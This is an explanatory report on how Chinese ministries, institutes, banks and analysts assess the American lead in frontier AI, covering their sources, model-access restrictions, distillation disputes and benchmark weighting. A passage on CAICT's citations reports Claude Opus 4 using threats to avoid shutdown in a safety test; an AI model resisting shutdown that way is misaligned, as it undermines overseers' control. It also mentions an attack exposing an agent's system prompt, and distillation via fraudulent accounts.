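# How Chinese officials and analysts assess American AI progress

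## Who assesses American AI in China, and for whom

Chinese ministries, universities, companies and newspapers regularly publish assessments of how far American artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced and how far China trails it. Most of these assessments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies have led in such models since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Chinese officials have had to decide how large that lead is, whether it is growing, and what to do about it. They rely on a fairly small set of institutions to answer these questions, most of which have a stake in the answers.

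### Institutes under the ministries

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms, electronics and software, has two research institutes that follow AI closely. The better known abroad is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In its *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of services, CAICT describes itself as a research institution directly under the ministry. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), an American reference work on Chinese technology policy, also places it under the ministry. CAICT used to be the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. It still works on standards and technical trials, and it now tests AI models too. Its benchmark system, Fangsheng, scores and compares American and Chinese models on the same fixed sets of tasks. In CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a survey of the AI industry, the models tested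 include OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

The ministry's other institute, CCID, studies electronics and software and is as much a business as a think tank. It also describes itself as directly under the industry ministry in a recruitment notice for postdoctoral researchers, *中国电子信息产业发展研究院2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告* (2025). It has more than 2,600 staff, 19 research institutes in its think-tank arm and a software testing centre, and it controls 20 companies. It says it has served more than 20 central ministries, 400 local governments and 5,000 companies. CCID (2023) reported in its house magazine that its AI laboratory, a ministry key laboratory, was stepping up work on evaluating large models.

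Both institutes help promote the industry they measure. CAICT calls itself both a national think tank and a platform for industrial development. Such an institute has reason to report that ministry policy is working, but also to report a shortfall that calls for more money, so it could be biased in either direction.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) answers to a different body, the Ministry of Science and Technology, which lists it on its *Affiliated Agencies* page. Knowledgespeak, a trade news service for academic publishing, says ISTIC supplies information for the ministry's strategy and decisions. Founded in 1956, the institute has a speciality in scientometrics, the statistical study of scientific output, and set up a joint laboratory for it with the information company Thomson Reuters. Given that background, ISTIC will tend to assess American AI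 by its papers, citations and patents, whereas CAICT looks at test scores.

### Universities, companies, newspapers and spies

University centres write more about strategy than about measurement. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing opened in November 2018 and has run a programme on AI since 2019. In June 2026 it published *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of essays by Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues (2026) on how China and the United States develop, use and govern AI. CISS timed the collection to follow a meeting in Beijing a month earlier, at which the Chinese and American presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI. Two of the five essayists work elsewhere, at Tongji University and Peking University, so a CISS publication can include views from outside Tsinghua.

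CISS has also held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, since October 2019. The ministry institutes mostly lack such a channel. CISS scholars have presumably learned some of what they know about American thinking from Americans in person. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai and the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies at Renmin University in Beijing work on similar questions.

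Company laboratories know the most about the models themselves. Engineers at DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, compare their work with American models because customers do. These companies also sell their models, so their release announcements also serve as advertisements.

Newspapers and news agencies under state or Party control publish articles for readers at home and abroad. Agencies such as Xinhua also compile unpublished internal reports for officials. The institute CCID runs newspapers and journals too, including *China Electronics News* (中国电子报), so it may write an assessment, publish it and report on its reception.

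Security officials look at American AI for what it could do to China, and they care about the size of the American lead mainly for that reason. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, publicly warned of AI's power to wage "cognitive warfare against China" and of threats to political and ideological security, as VandeHei (2026) reported in *Inside China's mind on AI* for the American news site Axios. Such a warning is compatible with almost any estimate of the lead, because even an American model only slightly better than China's could worry a security ministry if Chinese citizens used it.

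### How a finding reaches a leader

The most straightforward way for an assessment to reach officials is for a ministry to commission it. According to a note included by Xiao and colleagues, CISS takes on research projects from the foreign, science and finance ministries, among others. The ministry picks the question and receives the answer, whether or not a version is published.

Drafting official documents is another route, and perhaps a more powerful one. In its 2021 catalogue, CAICT counted 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents whose drafting it had led since 2013. Nine of the 17 were State Council documents, and the other eight came from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Analysts who help write a plan do not need to persuade its readers afterwards, because their view of where China stands is already in the text, usually without a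 name attached.

Institutes also send short reports upwards on their own initiative. A January 2024 meeting at CCID, which the institute's magazine described at length (CCID, 2024), gives a rare view of how a ministry asks for them. Xin Guobin, a vice-minister, told the institute to look for early signs, trends and hidden problems, and to act as the ministry's "telescope". CCID's president, Zhang Li, promised stronger support for decision-makers and a better flow of information upwards. Officials from 19 of the ministry's offices and departments attended. The meeting covered industrial policy in general, including AI, but a report on American models would go through the same channel.

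The reward for a good report is a *pishi* (批示), a written comment or instruction from a leader who has read it. The National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which does strategic intelligence work on science, lists repeated *pishi* from leaders at various levels among its achievements for 2016–2020. Institutes advertise these comments much as academics advertise citations, but they seldom publish the reports that earned them, so outsiders can learn that a leader responded to a report but not what it said.

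The Politburo, the Party's inner leadership of about two dozen people, invites scholars to lecture at its collective study sessions. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at a session on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at another in April 2025. State media published Xi Jinping's remarks from both sessions but not the lectures.

Company views also enter the system through lower-profile events. In March 2024 CCID, a ministry institute, invited An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba's cloud business, to address its staff. By one count, China then had some 300 large models, but An said that no more than ten Chinese developers could keep pace with international work on foundation models. In this case, CCID published his sober assessment.

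### Public and internal assessments

The Bank of China, one of the country's big state-owned banks, grades its research by who may read it. In October 2025 its research institute released a note by Xu (2025), *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*, comparing how AI serves industry in China and the United States. The note has one star, which a key on the cover defines as open to the public. Two stars mean circulation throughout the bank, and three mean internal reference material.

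So the bank's economists write for at least three audiences, and outsiders see the work meant for the widest one. A bank differs from a ministry, so its grades do not prove that CAICT or ISTIC sorts papers the same way, but it would be surprising if they were less careful. CCID has a confidentiality office, which reported on its work at the institute's quarterly meeting in April 2024. Published Chinese assessments are best read as the public part of a larger body of writing.

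Internal papers may be more pessimistic than public ones, but the grades don't support that assumption. The papers may instead be more technical, or about the bank's own clients. In a fairly blunt public note, Xu writes that a shortage of AI chips holds back Chinese models, that markets fear the United States will pull away again, and that American customers pay better. Published work by Chinese institutions is good evidence of what they are willing to say openly, but weaker evidence of what their government believes.

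### Three meanings of "the gap"

"The gap" between American and Chinese AI can mean a difference in scores, a lag in time or a difference in resources, but writers on both sides treat it as one quantity.

A score gap is the difference between the scores of the best American and the best Chinese model on a benchmark. Xu, citing Stanford University's AI Index, puts it at 17.5% in 2023 and 0.3% in 2024 on leading benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A time lag is the number of months before a Chinese model matches what an American model could already do. A resource gap is a difference in money, researchers, electricity and, above all, compute, which means the chips and computing time used to train and run models.

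Scores and lags are linked by simple arithmetic. While progress is steady,

score gap ≈ pace of progress × time lag.

Two analysts can disagree about whether China is falling further behind, and both be right, if one measures the gap in test scores and the other in months. Suppose the best American model gains 10 points a year on some test and China follows six months behind. The score gap is about 5 points. If American progress speeds up to 20 points a year and China stays six months behind, the score gap doubles to 10 points while the time gap stays the same.

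The opposite happens when the leading models of both countries approach full marks. No model can score above 100%, so the score gap has to shrink, even if the lag is the same or longer. To interpret a figure such as 0.3%, readers therefore also need to know how hard the test was for the best models of the day. The same two models might be far apart on a newer and harder test.

Resources can move in the opposite direction from both of the other measures. CAICT reports that the American company xAI had 230,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus computing cluster and was building a second that would start with 550,000. OpenAI was planning data centres with a capacity of 10 gigawatts, or perhaps four or five million chips. CAICT expects the power of the world's largest clusters to grow about 4.2-fold a year for three years, compared with a doubling each year since 2019. Outside the United States, it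 names the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India as planning gigawatt-scale clusters, but not China. Yet the score gap in Xu's figures had almost closed before that building boom began.

Efficiency explains part of this. According to CAICT, DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that designing models, software and hardware use together could produce high performance at low cost. A country with fewer chips can close a gap in scores by using them more efficiently, at least until its rival adopts the same methods on more chips. How a company divides its chips also matters, because chips answering customers' questions are not training the next model. Xu suggests that DeepSeek may have held back compute from its consumer products to prioritize basic models. Heavy use is therefore a poor guide to capability. ByteDance's cloud service was processing 30 trillion tokens (the small units of text that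 models read and write) a day in October 2025, not far below the 42 trillion that CAICT gives for Google.

Comparison is complicated because the two countries' companies sell different things. Most leading American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the maker's service, often through an API, by sending requests from their own software to the maker's servers. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Prices differ accordingly. Xu compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at $75 per million tokens of input, with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, at 2.40 yuan, and concludes that the real contest is between closed and open ecosystems and that model scores are secondary. That may be true, but it is also a convenient conclusion for China, whose models have lower scores and lower prices.

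### Where the models stand in late 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and all three keep them closed. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. In September 2026, VandeHei estimated that China was about six months behind, as did most experts Axios had consulted, but he conceded that nobody has a firm way to measure the lag and that every release changes the estimate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was first on his list of Chinese models to know. Chinese firms also made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. The American advantage was clearer in chips, where Huawei, China's main hope for a domestic supplier, was still well behind Nvidia.

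## The sources Chinese analysts use: papers, model access, leaks and American reports

Chinese analysts of American AI rely mostly on public material: research papers, the technical documents that American companies publish with their models, news reports, financial disclosures and outside trackers' estimates. Some analysts can also use the models. No single source covers everything they would want to know, and several omit the same things.

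### What each source covers

Research papers explain methods in the most detail, and Chinese researchers have long helped write them. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022. He also said that American companies now share less of their most advanced research as the scale and cost of compute have grown. Papers are therefore a better guide to university research, and to methods from a few years ago, than to how OpenAI or Anthropic trained its latest model.

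American companies usually release a major model with a system card that describes how they tested it and what went wrong. Analysts can learn from the card about weaknesses that a company would leave out of its advertising. System cards for closed models rarely give the number of parameters, the contents of the training data or the compute used.

API access lets analysts test models with their own questions, so they do not have to rely on the tests a company chose to report. They can also measure speed and cost. CAICT's Fangsheng scores for American models depend on this kind of access. But analysts see only what the service returns, and a company can change the model behind it without telling them.

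Financial disclosures are most useful for measuring the gap in resources. Listed companies report their capital spending to investors, and Chan puts Microsoft's spending on AI at about $80 billion in 2025, compared with Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years. He puts the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. These totals do not separate spending on training models from spending on serving customers.

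Trackers try to provide information that the companies don't publish. Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimates the data and compute behind major models. Artificial Analysis, a commercial service, ranks models by performance and price. Chinese institutes use both, along with Stanford's AI Index. A Chinese estimate of the American lead may therefore be partly based on American estimates, and agreement between the two countries' assessments is weaker evidence than it would be if each had measured independently.

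### The citations in CAICT's 2026 report

The AI industry survey that CAICT published in January 2026 has 45 footnotes, and it names further sources in the text and under its charts. Nine footnotes cite papers on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post work, often before peer review. Ten cite companies' web pages or posts, and nine cite news reports and other websites. Five are explanatory notes that cite no source. The other twelve cite market research, government and standards documents, executives' statements, CAICT's own publications and a report by Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies AI risks.

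Only about 15 of the 45 footnotes support a statement about an American company, model, law or product. The breakdown below sorts CAICT's statements about the United States by source, including sources that CAICT names only in the text.

| Source | What CAICT takes from it about the United States |
|---|---|
| CAICT's own tests | Leading Chinese models match foreign ones in basic abilities but trail clearly in reasoning |
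| Epoch AI | The growth of the largest computing clusters, and the amount of data used to train the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models |
| Artificial Analysis | Nothing directly: CAICT cites it to show that Chinese models rank near the top worldwide |
| arXiv papers | How GPT-5 routes questions, a training method from Meta, and Nvidia's use of generated video to train robots |
| Bank forecast | Morgan Stanley's forecast that 11 large cloud companies worldwide would invest $445 billion in 2025 |
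| Executives' statements | Google's daily token count, and Elon Musk's prediction of an American electricity shortage in mid or late 2026 |
| Company web pages | Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind's watermarking and a robot made by Figure AI |
| News reports | Threats by Claude Opus 4 in a safety test, and an American court's fine for lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT |
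| No source given | American AI investment, and the size of xAI's and OpenAI's computing clusters |

CAICT documents some side issues better than its main comparisons. For example, it reports without a source that American AI companies raised $38.1 billion in the first half of 2025, about ten times the $3.67 billion raised by Chinese ones. The American figure also looks low, since OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round in March 2025. CAICT may have counted only the money received by June, but readers can't check.

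CAICT's forecast for computing clusters is easier to trace. It presents the growth rate of about 4.2-fold a year as its own estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.3, and credits both itself and Epoch AI, an American institute, under the chart. Epoch AI is also the source for CAICT's charts of training data. The best-known American developers do not publish how much data they used to train their recent models, so CAICT relies on outside estimates.

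CAICT often cites a secondary source when the original is public. OpenAI described how GPT-5 sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length, but CAICT cites a paper by other researchers who were proposing their own routing method. It also cites a news article for the finding that Claude Opus 4 used threats to avoid being shut down in 84% of tests. The number comes from Anthropic's system card for the model, where Anthropic explained that it had invented the scenario and left the model few other options. CAICT omits those conditions, which makes the threats look more like ordinary behaviour than they were.

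CAICT also makes some plain mistakes. It gives the same archive number for two different papers. It cites a law on fake intimate images that President Trump signed in May 2025, but links to a bill from the previous Congress. It credits Epoch AI under a chart of how well Chinese cloud platforms run a DeepSeek model, although the text attributes the data to CAICT's own monitoring. None of these errors affects the comparison of the two countries, but they suggest that CAICT did not check its references very closely.

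The report, a public account of American AI by a widely read ministry institute, draws largely on the institute's own tests, American trackers, papers and the press. None of its 45 footnotes cites an American system card or a company's securities filing. This is only one report by one institute, and its authors may well have read more than they cited.

### Organised collection of open information

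China has long paid people to read foreign science. According to an older study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the legal basis for this work dates from 1958, and about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field staff do it. The central government directs the system, but separate organisations at every level of government run it. These organisations put great weight on metrics and on contact with the officials who use their reports. According to CSET's *Open-Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis*, the United States has no equivalent because its intelligence agencies have favoured classified collection.

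The Chinese word for this work, *qingbao* (情报), can mean intelligence or information, and CSET notes that Chinese authorities do not naturally separate the two. A technical intelligence institute in China is therefore often more like a research library than a spy agency. The science ministry has a national institute, ISTIC, and provinces and cities have their own.

Xu Yanling and Deng Mingrong (2025), two researchers at Beijing's municipal institute, applied these methods to AI in *技术情报视域下人工智能技术创新发展建议*. They define technical intelligence as information about outside scientific or technological threats, opportunities and developments that could greatly affect an organisation's competitive position. The term also covers the process of acquiring, monitoring, analysing and tracking that information and giving warning. They used two commercial databases and their academy's own tool for gathering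 data in bulk, *Keqing Toutiao* (科情头条, "Science Headlines").

One group of Chinese analysts searched Web of Science, an index of academic journals, for papers from 2018 to 2023 that mentioned artificial intelligence, deep learning or semantic analysis, and found 270,875. China produced 33% of them and the United States 20%. The analysts then took the most-cited tenth as the research frontier and mapped which keywords appeared together and which countries and institutions wrote papers together. They did much the same with about 700,000 patents from the incoPat database.

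Xu and Deng found that the United States was China's most frequent research partner, and they warned that American controls on visas and joint research would restrict this collaboration. Co-authors learn things that are not in the finished paper, so the controls may deprive China of some unpublished knowledge as well as some research. Xu and Deng also counted 813 AI companies and other bodies on American government sanctions lists by June 2024, which gave them some idea of what Washington wanted to protect.

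The study has serious weaknesses as an assessment of frontier models, though. Xu and Deng ran their searches in September 2023 and published in July 2025. Their search terms for papers did not include "language model". The main American AI companies they identified from patent data were IBM, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were missing because a company can lead in frontier models while patenting little. Xu and Deng conclude that China is first in papers and patents and second only to the United States in AI overall. Their data support the first claim, but counts of papers and patents could hardly show a lead built on unpublished methods and very large computers.

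### Who may use American models

An analyst can avoid these problems by testing a model directly, but American companies have made that increasingly hard for people in China. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, were unavailable there by September 2025. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic, which already did not sell its Claude models in China, extended its ban to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* gave distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, as one reason for the change.

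On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers, including Americans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) recorded. The order changed little for Chinese companies, which already could not lawfully buy anything from Anthropic, but it showed that foreign analysts could lose access to a model overnight.

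OpenAI and Google were less strict. In July 2026 both confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, 2026) reported that the sales broke no American law because export controls applied to particular companies and places, and Singapore was not restricted. A large Chinese company with a Singapore office could then lawfully study GPT and Gemini models but not Claude.

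The rules tightened again in the autumn. On 8 October Anthropic clarified that, from 12 November, its policy would also cover companies that are under Chinese control but not majority Chinese-owned. On 21 October OpenAI said that, from 20 November, it would review outside services that connect users directly to its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports both changes. In the same month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described a broad effort by the US government and American AI companies to limit Chinese access to chips and models.

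People in China still use the restricted models. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code and were eager to try each new version. Many Chinese specialists therefore know the American models from daily work as well as from published scores. Official bodies seem to have access too. CAICT tested Claude 4.5 in late 2025, after Anthropic had tightened its ban, and did not explain in its report how it had gained access to the model.

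### Distillation as a way to learn about a rival

Companies can use a rival's model on a much larger scale to train their own. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, set out a well-known version of distillation in 2015, in which a small model learns to copy the probabilities that a large one assigns to every possible answer. A company that has only API access usually gets the text of the answer and no full set of probabilities. It collects many prompts and answers, then adjusts its own model to make this quantity as small as possible:

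training loss = − Σ log p(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the stronger model's answer, and p(y | x) is the probability that the weaker model gives that answer. The sum covers all the collected pairs. As the loss falls, the weaker model becomes more likely to answer as the stronger one did.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made similar complaints to a House committee, and Google had published its own report. Toner (2026) cited both in testimony to the Senate.

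The prompts Anthropic described suggest what a rival wanted to learn. All three campaigns targeted the abilities Anthropic lists as Claude's most distinctive: coding, using software tools and reasoning through tasks with many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A company that collects enough grades gets a rough copy of the American model's way of judging answers.

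Distillation can also show what has changed between two versions of a model. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting answers when a new Claude model came out, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By sending the same prompts to the old and new versions, engineers could find out within days which abilities had improved, without waiting for benchmark results. It is not known whether MiniMax made such comparisons, but its data would have allowed them.

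The method gives much less insight into how a model works. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. This plausible account may be excellent training material, but it may not match the process that led to the answer. Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning, but does not say how far Moonshot succeeded. Neither approach would reveal the model's size, its training data or the tasks Anthropic trained it on.

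Outsiders cannot fully check these allegations because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and account details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with all three companies and has long supported controls on chip exports to China. In the same post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. Still, its account is specific enough that an outright denial from the companies would have been informative. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

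The accusations then grew. A White House memo in April 2026 described "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign groups based mainly in China, and the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of the largest campaign yet. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Party-run newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used way of compressing models and said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

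On 8 September three American security agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns.

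China's commerce ministry answered the next day. Its spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said American companies had distilled many Chinese models. The spokesperson attributed the complaint to American "anxiety and double standards" and threatened countermeasures. The charge of double standards is partly fair, since American companies freely use Chinese open-weight models. But those models' makers released them for others to use, whereas Anthropic complained about false accounts and broken terms of service. In its published reply, the ministry did not address the accounts or deny that Chinese companies had trained on Claude's answers.

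In the *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications said the accusations came because rapid Chinese progress had made Washington anxious about its lead. On that view, the allegations are evidence that China is not far behind, since the Americans would otherwise complain less loudly. The American agencies would say instead that China looks close partly because it has copied.

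Chan takes a middle position. He told the House committee that distillation campaigns were serious but could improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had published real innovations which American researchers recognised. That seems right, given how much original engineering DeepSeek and others have documented. If the access rules of November 2026 hold, it may become clearer how much Chinese laboratories rely on the outputs of American models to stay close to their American competitors. If distillation mattered a great deal, the lag should grow as Chinese companies lose access to new American models.

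### Leaks

There is little public evidence that Chinese analysts rely on leaked American documents. The only leak in CAICT's report concerns Manus, an agent product founded by Chinese entrepreneurs. An attack in March 2025 exposed Manus's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), its tools and how it carried out tasks. CAICT cites this as a security failure and draws no conclusion about the product's abilities. A similar leak from an American company would show a competitor how a product fits together, but not how its model was trained.

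Some confidential American material reaches Chinese readers through the Western press. Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters. *Global Times* reported the letter's contents, including Anthropic's concern that distillation would help China match Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. This is a documented but mild case of Chinese commentary based on an unpublished American document, since a reporter in any country could have written the same story.

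In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The case concerned technology for companies to use, and nothing in it shows that the material reached an institute such as CAICT or changed an official estimate of the American lead. If Chinese intelligence services do pass stolen documents to policy analysts, the analysts would use them in internal papers, and public reports would not cite them.

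### Unreleased models and training methods

Chinese analysts have very little information from any source about how American companies train their best models, and this can affect their conclusions. For example, CAICT writes that making models larger is unlikely to bring a fundamental change in the short term. Its evidence is that three Chinese models with about a trillion parameters each, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group, produced no leap comparable to OpenAI's o1. CAICT doesn't compare them with American models of known size because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Its conclusion might be correct, but three Chinese models trained with limited compute aren't enough evidence to establish it.

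The same difficulty affects CAICT's statement that DeepSeek's GRPO has become the reinforcement learning method that developers of large models use most. This may well be true of developers who publish their methods, but the leading American companies mostly do not, so outsiders cannot tell which methods they use.

Unreleased models are harder still to assess, because outsiders have no API to test and usually no system card to read. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese developer Z.AI, has also raised this problem. Even friendly governments can lack access. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release, and Chen and Li passed the story on to Chinese readers.

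This leads to an error in any time lag that analysts calculate from release dates. Companies in both countries keep a finished model in-house for a while, and the true lag depends on how long each of them waits:

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + (American holding time − Chinese holding time)

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model six months after an American company released an equivalent one. If the American company had held its model back for four months and the Chinese company for one, the Chinese company was nine months behind. Analysts in Beijing can look up the release dates, and they may be able to ask a Chinese developer how long it waited, but they would have to guess how long the American company did.

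## Chinese tests of American models

CAICT uses its Fangsheng benchmark system to test Chinese models and American models that are on sale. The SuperCLUE leaderboard and a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong have also compared the two countries' models. American models usually lead on the hardest problems in these tests, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the questions.

### How Fangsheng works

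Fangsheng had reached version 3.0 by January 2026, when CAICT published its survey of the AI industry. Fangsheng has four parts: indicators, test methods, test data and testing tools. The indicators are the abilities that CAICT has chosen to measure in language models, multimodal models (which also handle images, sound or video), agents (which carry out tasks with many steps) and AI that controls robots. The methods determine how testers question a model and mark its answers, the data are the questions and tasks, and the tools are the software that runs the tests.

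CAICT thinks good testing now requires both fixed answers and judges, because fixed answers can't measure qualities such as creativity. Most maths problems have one right answer, so they are easy to mark, but an essay or a plan needs a judge, who may be a person or another model. CAICT praises LMArena, an American site where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

CAICT has also issued what it calls the industry's first international standard for benchmarking large models. Such a standard can let two laboratories test a model in the same way, but outsiders would still need the test questions to check CAICT's scores.

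By December 2025 CAICT had tested at least four American models and five Chinese ones. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. The Chinese ones were DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only that month, so CAICT must have tested it within weeks.

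CAICT does not specify which of Anthropic's three 4.5 models it tested. They ranged from the small Haiku to the large Opus, and if CAICT tested one of the smaller two, its results would understate what Anthropic could do.

CAICT reports that the overall ability of leading language models, American and Chinese together, rose by 30% between the end of 2024 and December 2025, and that their understanding of images and other media rose by more than 50%. Both figures are increases in Fangsheng scores, so they depend on how hard CAICT's questions are.

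### Equal in basic abilities, behind in reasoning

In Fangsheng's tests, leading Chinese language models were about level with foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning. CAICT calls the shortfall in reasoning one of the main causes of the gap in overall ability. All four foreign models that it names are American. CAICT may have an interest in reporting a shortfall, but tests elsewhere gave similar results.

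CAICT calls the reasoning gap clear but doesn't say how many points it is, since it shows the two trends in charts and gives no scores in its text. It also doesn't define the two categories precisely. Elsewhere in the survey, it writes that models worldwide are already good at understanding language, generating text and working in several languages, but still weak at complex reasoning. It also sorts abilities by strength and speed of improvement, and puts "basic reasoning" among the current strengths of large models. The Chinese shortfall is therefore probably in harder problems that require a model to get many steps right in a row.

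Easy questions may partly explain the apparent equality in basic abilities. CAICT acknowledges that older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, no longer test the limits of what models can do. The problem has since become common. *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”*, by the Chinese commentator Alter (2026), cites a count of 295 widely used benchmarks scored out of 100. The best model scored above 90 on 105 of them.

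CAICT wants officials to use these results. It argues that long-running tests, such as comparisons of Chinese and foreign models, can supply the data for national decisions and help ministries set industrial policy precisely and adjust it over time. *认知对齐·场景深耕·生态协同*, by China Telecom's Beijing research institute (2026), describes AI evaluation as core infrastructure that affects technological competition, industrial planning and the rules of governance.

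Officials who accepted CAICT's finding would have good reason to fund work on reasoning rather than, for example, fluency in more languages. But CAICT gives no example of a policy that a Fangsheng result has changed, and because it runs the tests, it has an interest in their being important.

### How weights change the gap

An overall score is an average, and whoever computes it has to decide how much each ability counts. With two abilities, the overall gap is:

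overall gap = (basic weight × basic gap) + (reasoning weight × reasoning gap)

In an invented example with the same pattern as CAICT's finding, an American and a Chinese model both score 90 for basic abilities, but the American model scores 70 for reasoning and the Chinese model scores 50.

| Weights | American model | Chinese model | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 50%, reasoning 50% | 80 | 70 | 10 points |
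| Basic 80%, reasoning 20% | 86 | 82 | 4 points |

The gap falls by more than half, although neither model has changed. Without altering any answers, an institute that wanted to report a small gap could give basic abilities more weight, and one that wanted to alarm its ministry could give reasoning more weight. Neither choice would be dishonest in itself, because someone who wants a model to write routine letters might reasonably count basic abilities at 80%, while a scientist would not.

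A leaderboard's weights can also decide which model comes first. SuperCLUE published the weights for its July 2026 round, which covered only 12 Chinese models, as the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026) reported in *中文大模型谁最强？*. Coding by agents counted for 25%, mathematical reasoning for 18% and planning by agents for 9%. Scientific reasoning, following precise instructions and avoiding invented facts counted for 16% each. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second with 70.68.

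Kimi K3 scored much higher than the other model on coding, with 75.79 points to 68.42. If coding had counted for a third of the total and the other five abilities had kept their relative weights, Kimi K3 would have come first by about a tenth of a point.

### SuperCLUE's comparison with GPT-5.4

SuperCLUE had included American models in its March 2026 round, which tested 22 models. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the best Chinese result at 71.53, 0.95 points below OpenAI's third-placed GPT-5.4. These figures come from *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (天天值得买, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina by an account whose name roughly means "worth buying every day". This is not an ideal source, so the figures need some caution.

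The post concludes that Doubao had joined the world's top tier, but the 0.95-point gap it measures is to GPT-5.4, which ranked third. The two models above GPT-5.4 must also have been foreign, because Doubao was the best Chinese model. Doubao therefore trailed the leader by at least 0.95 points, and probably more.

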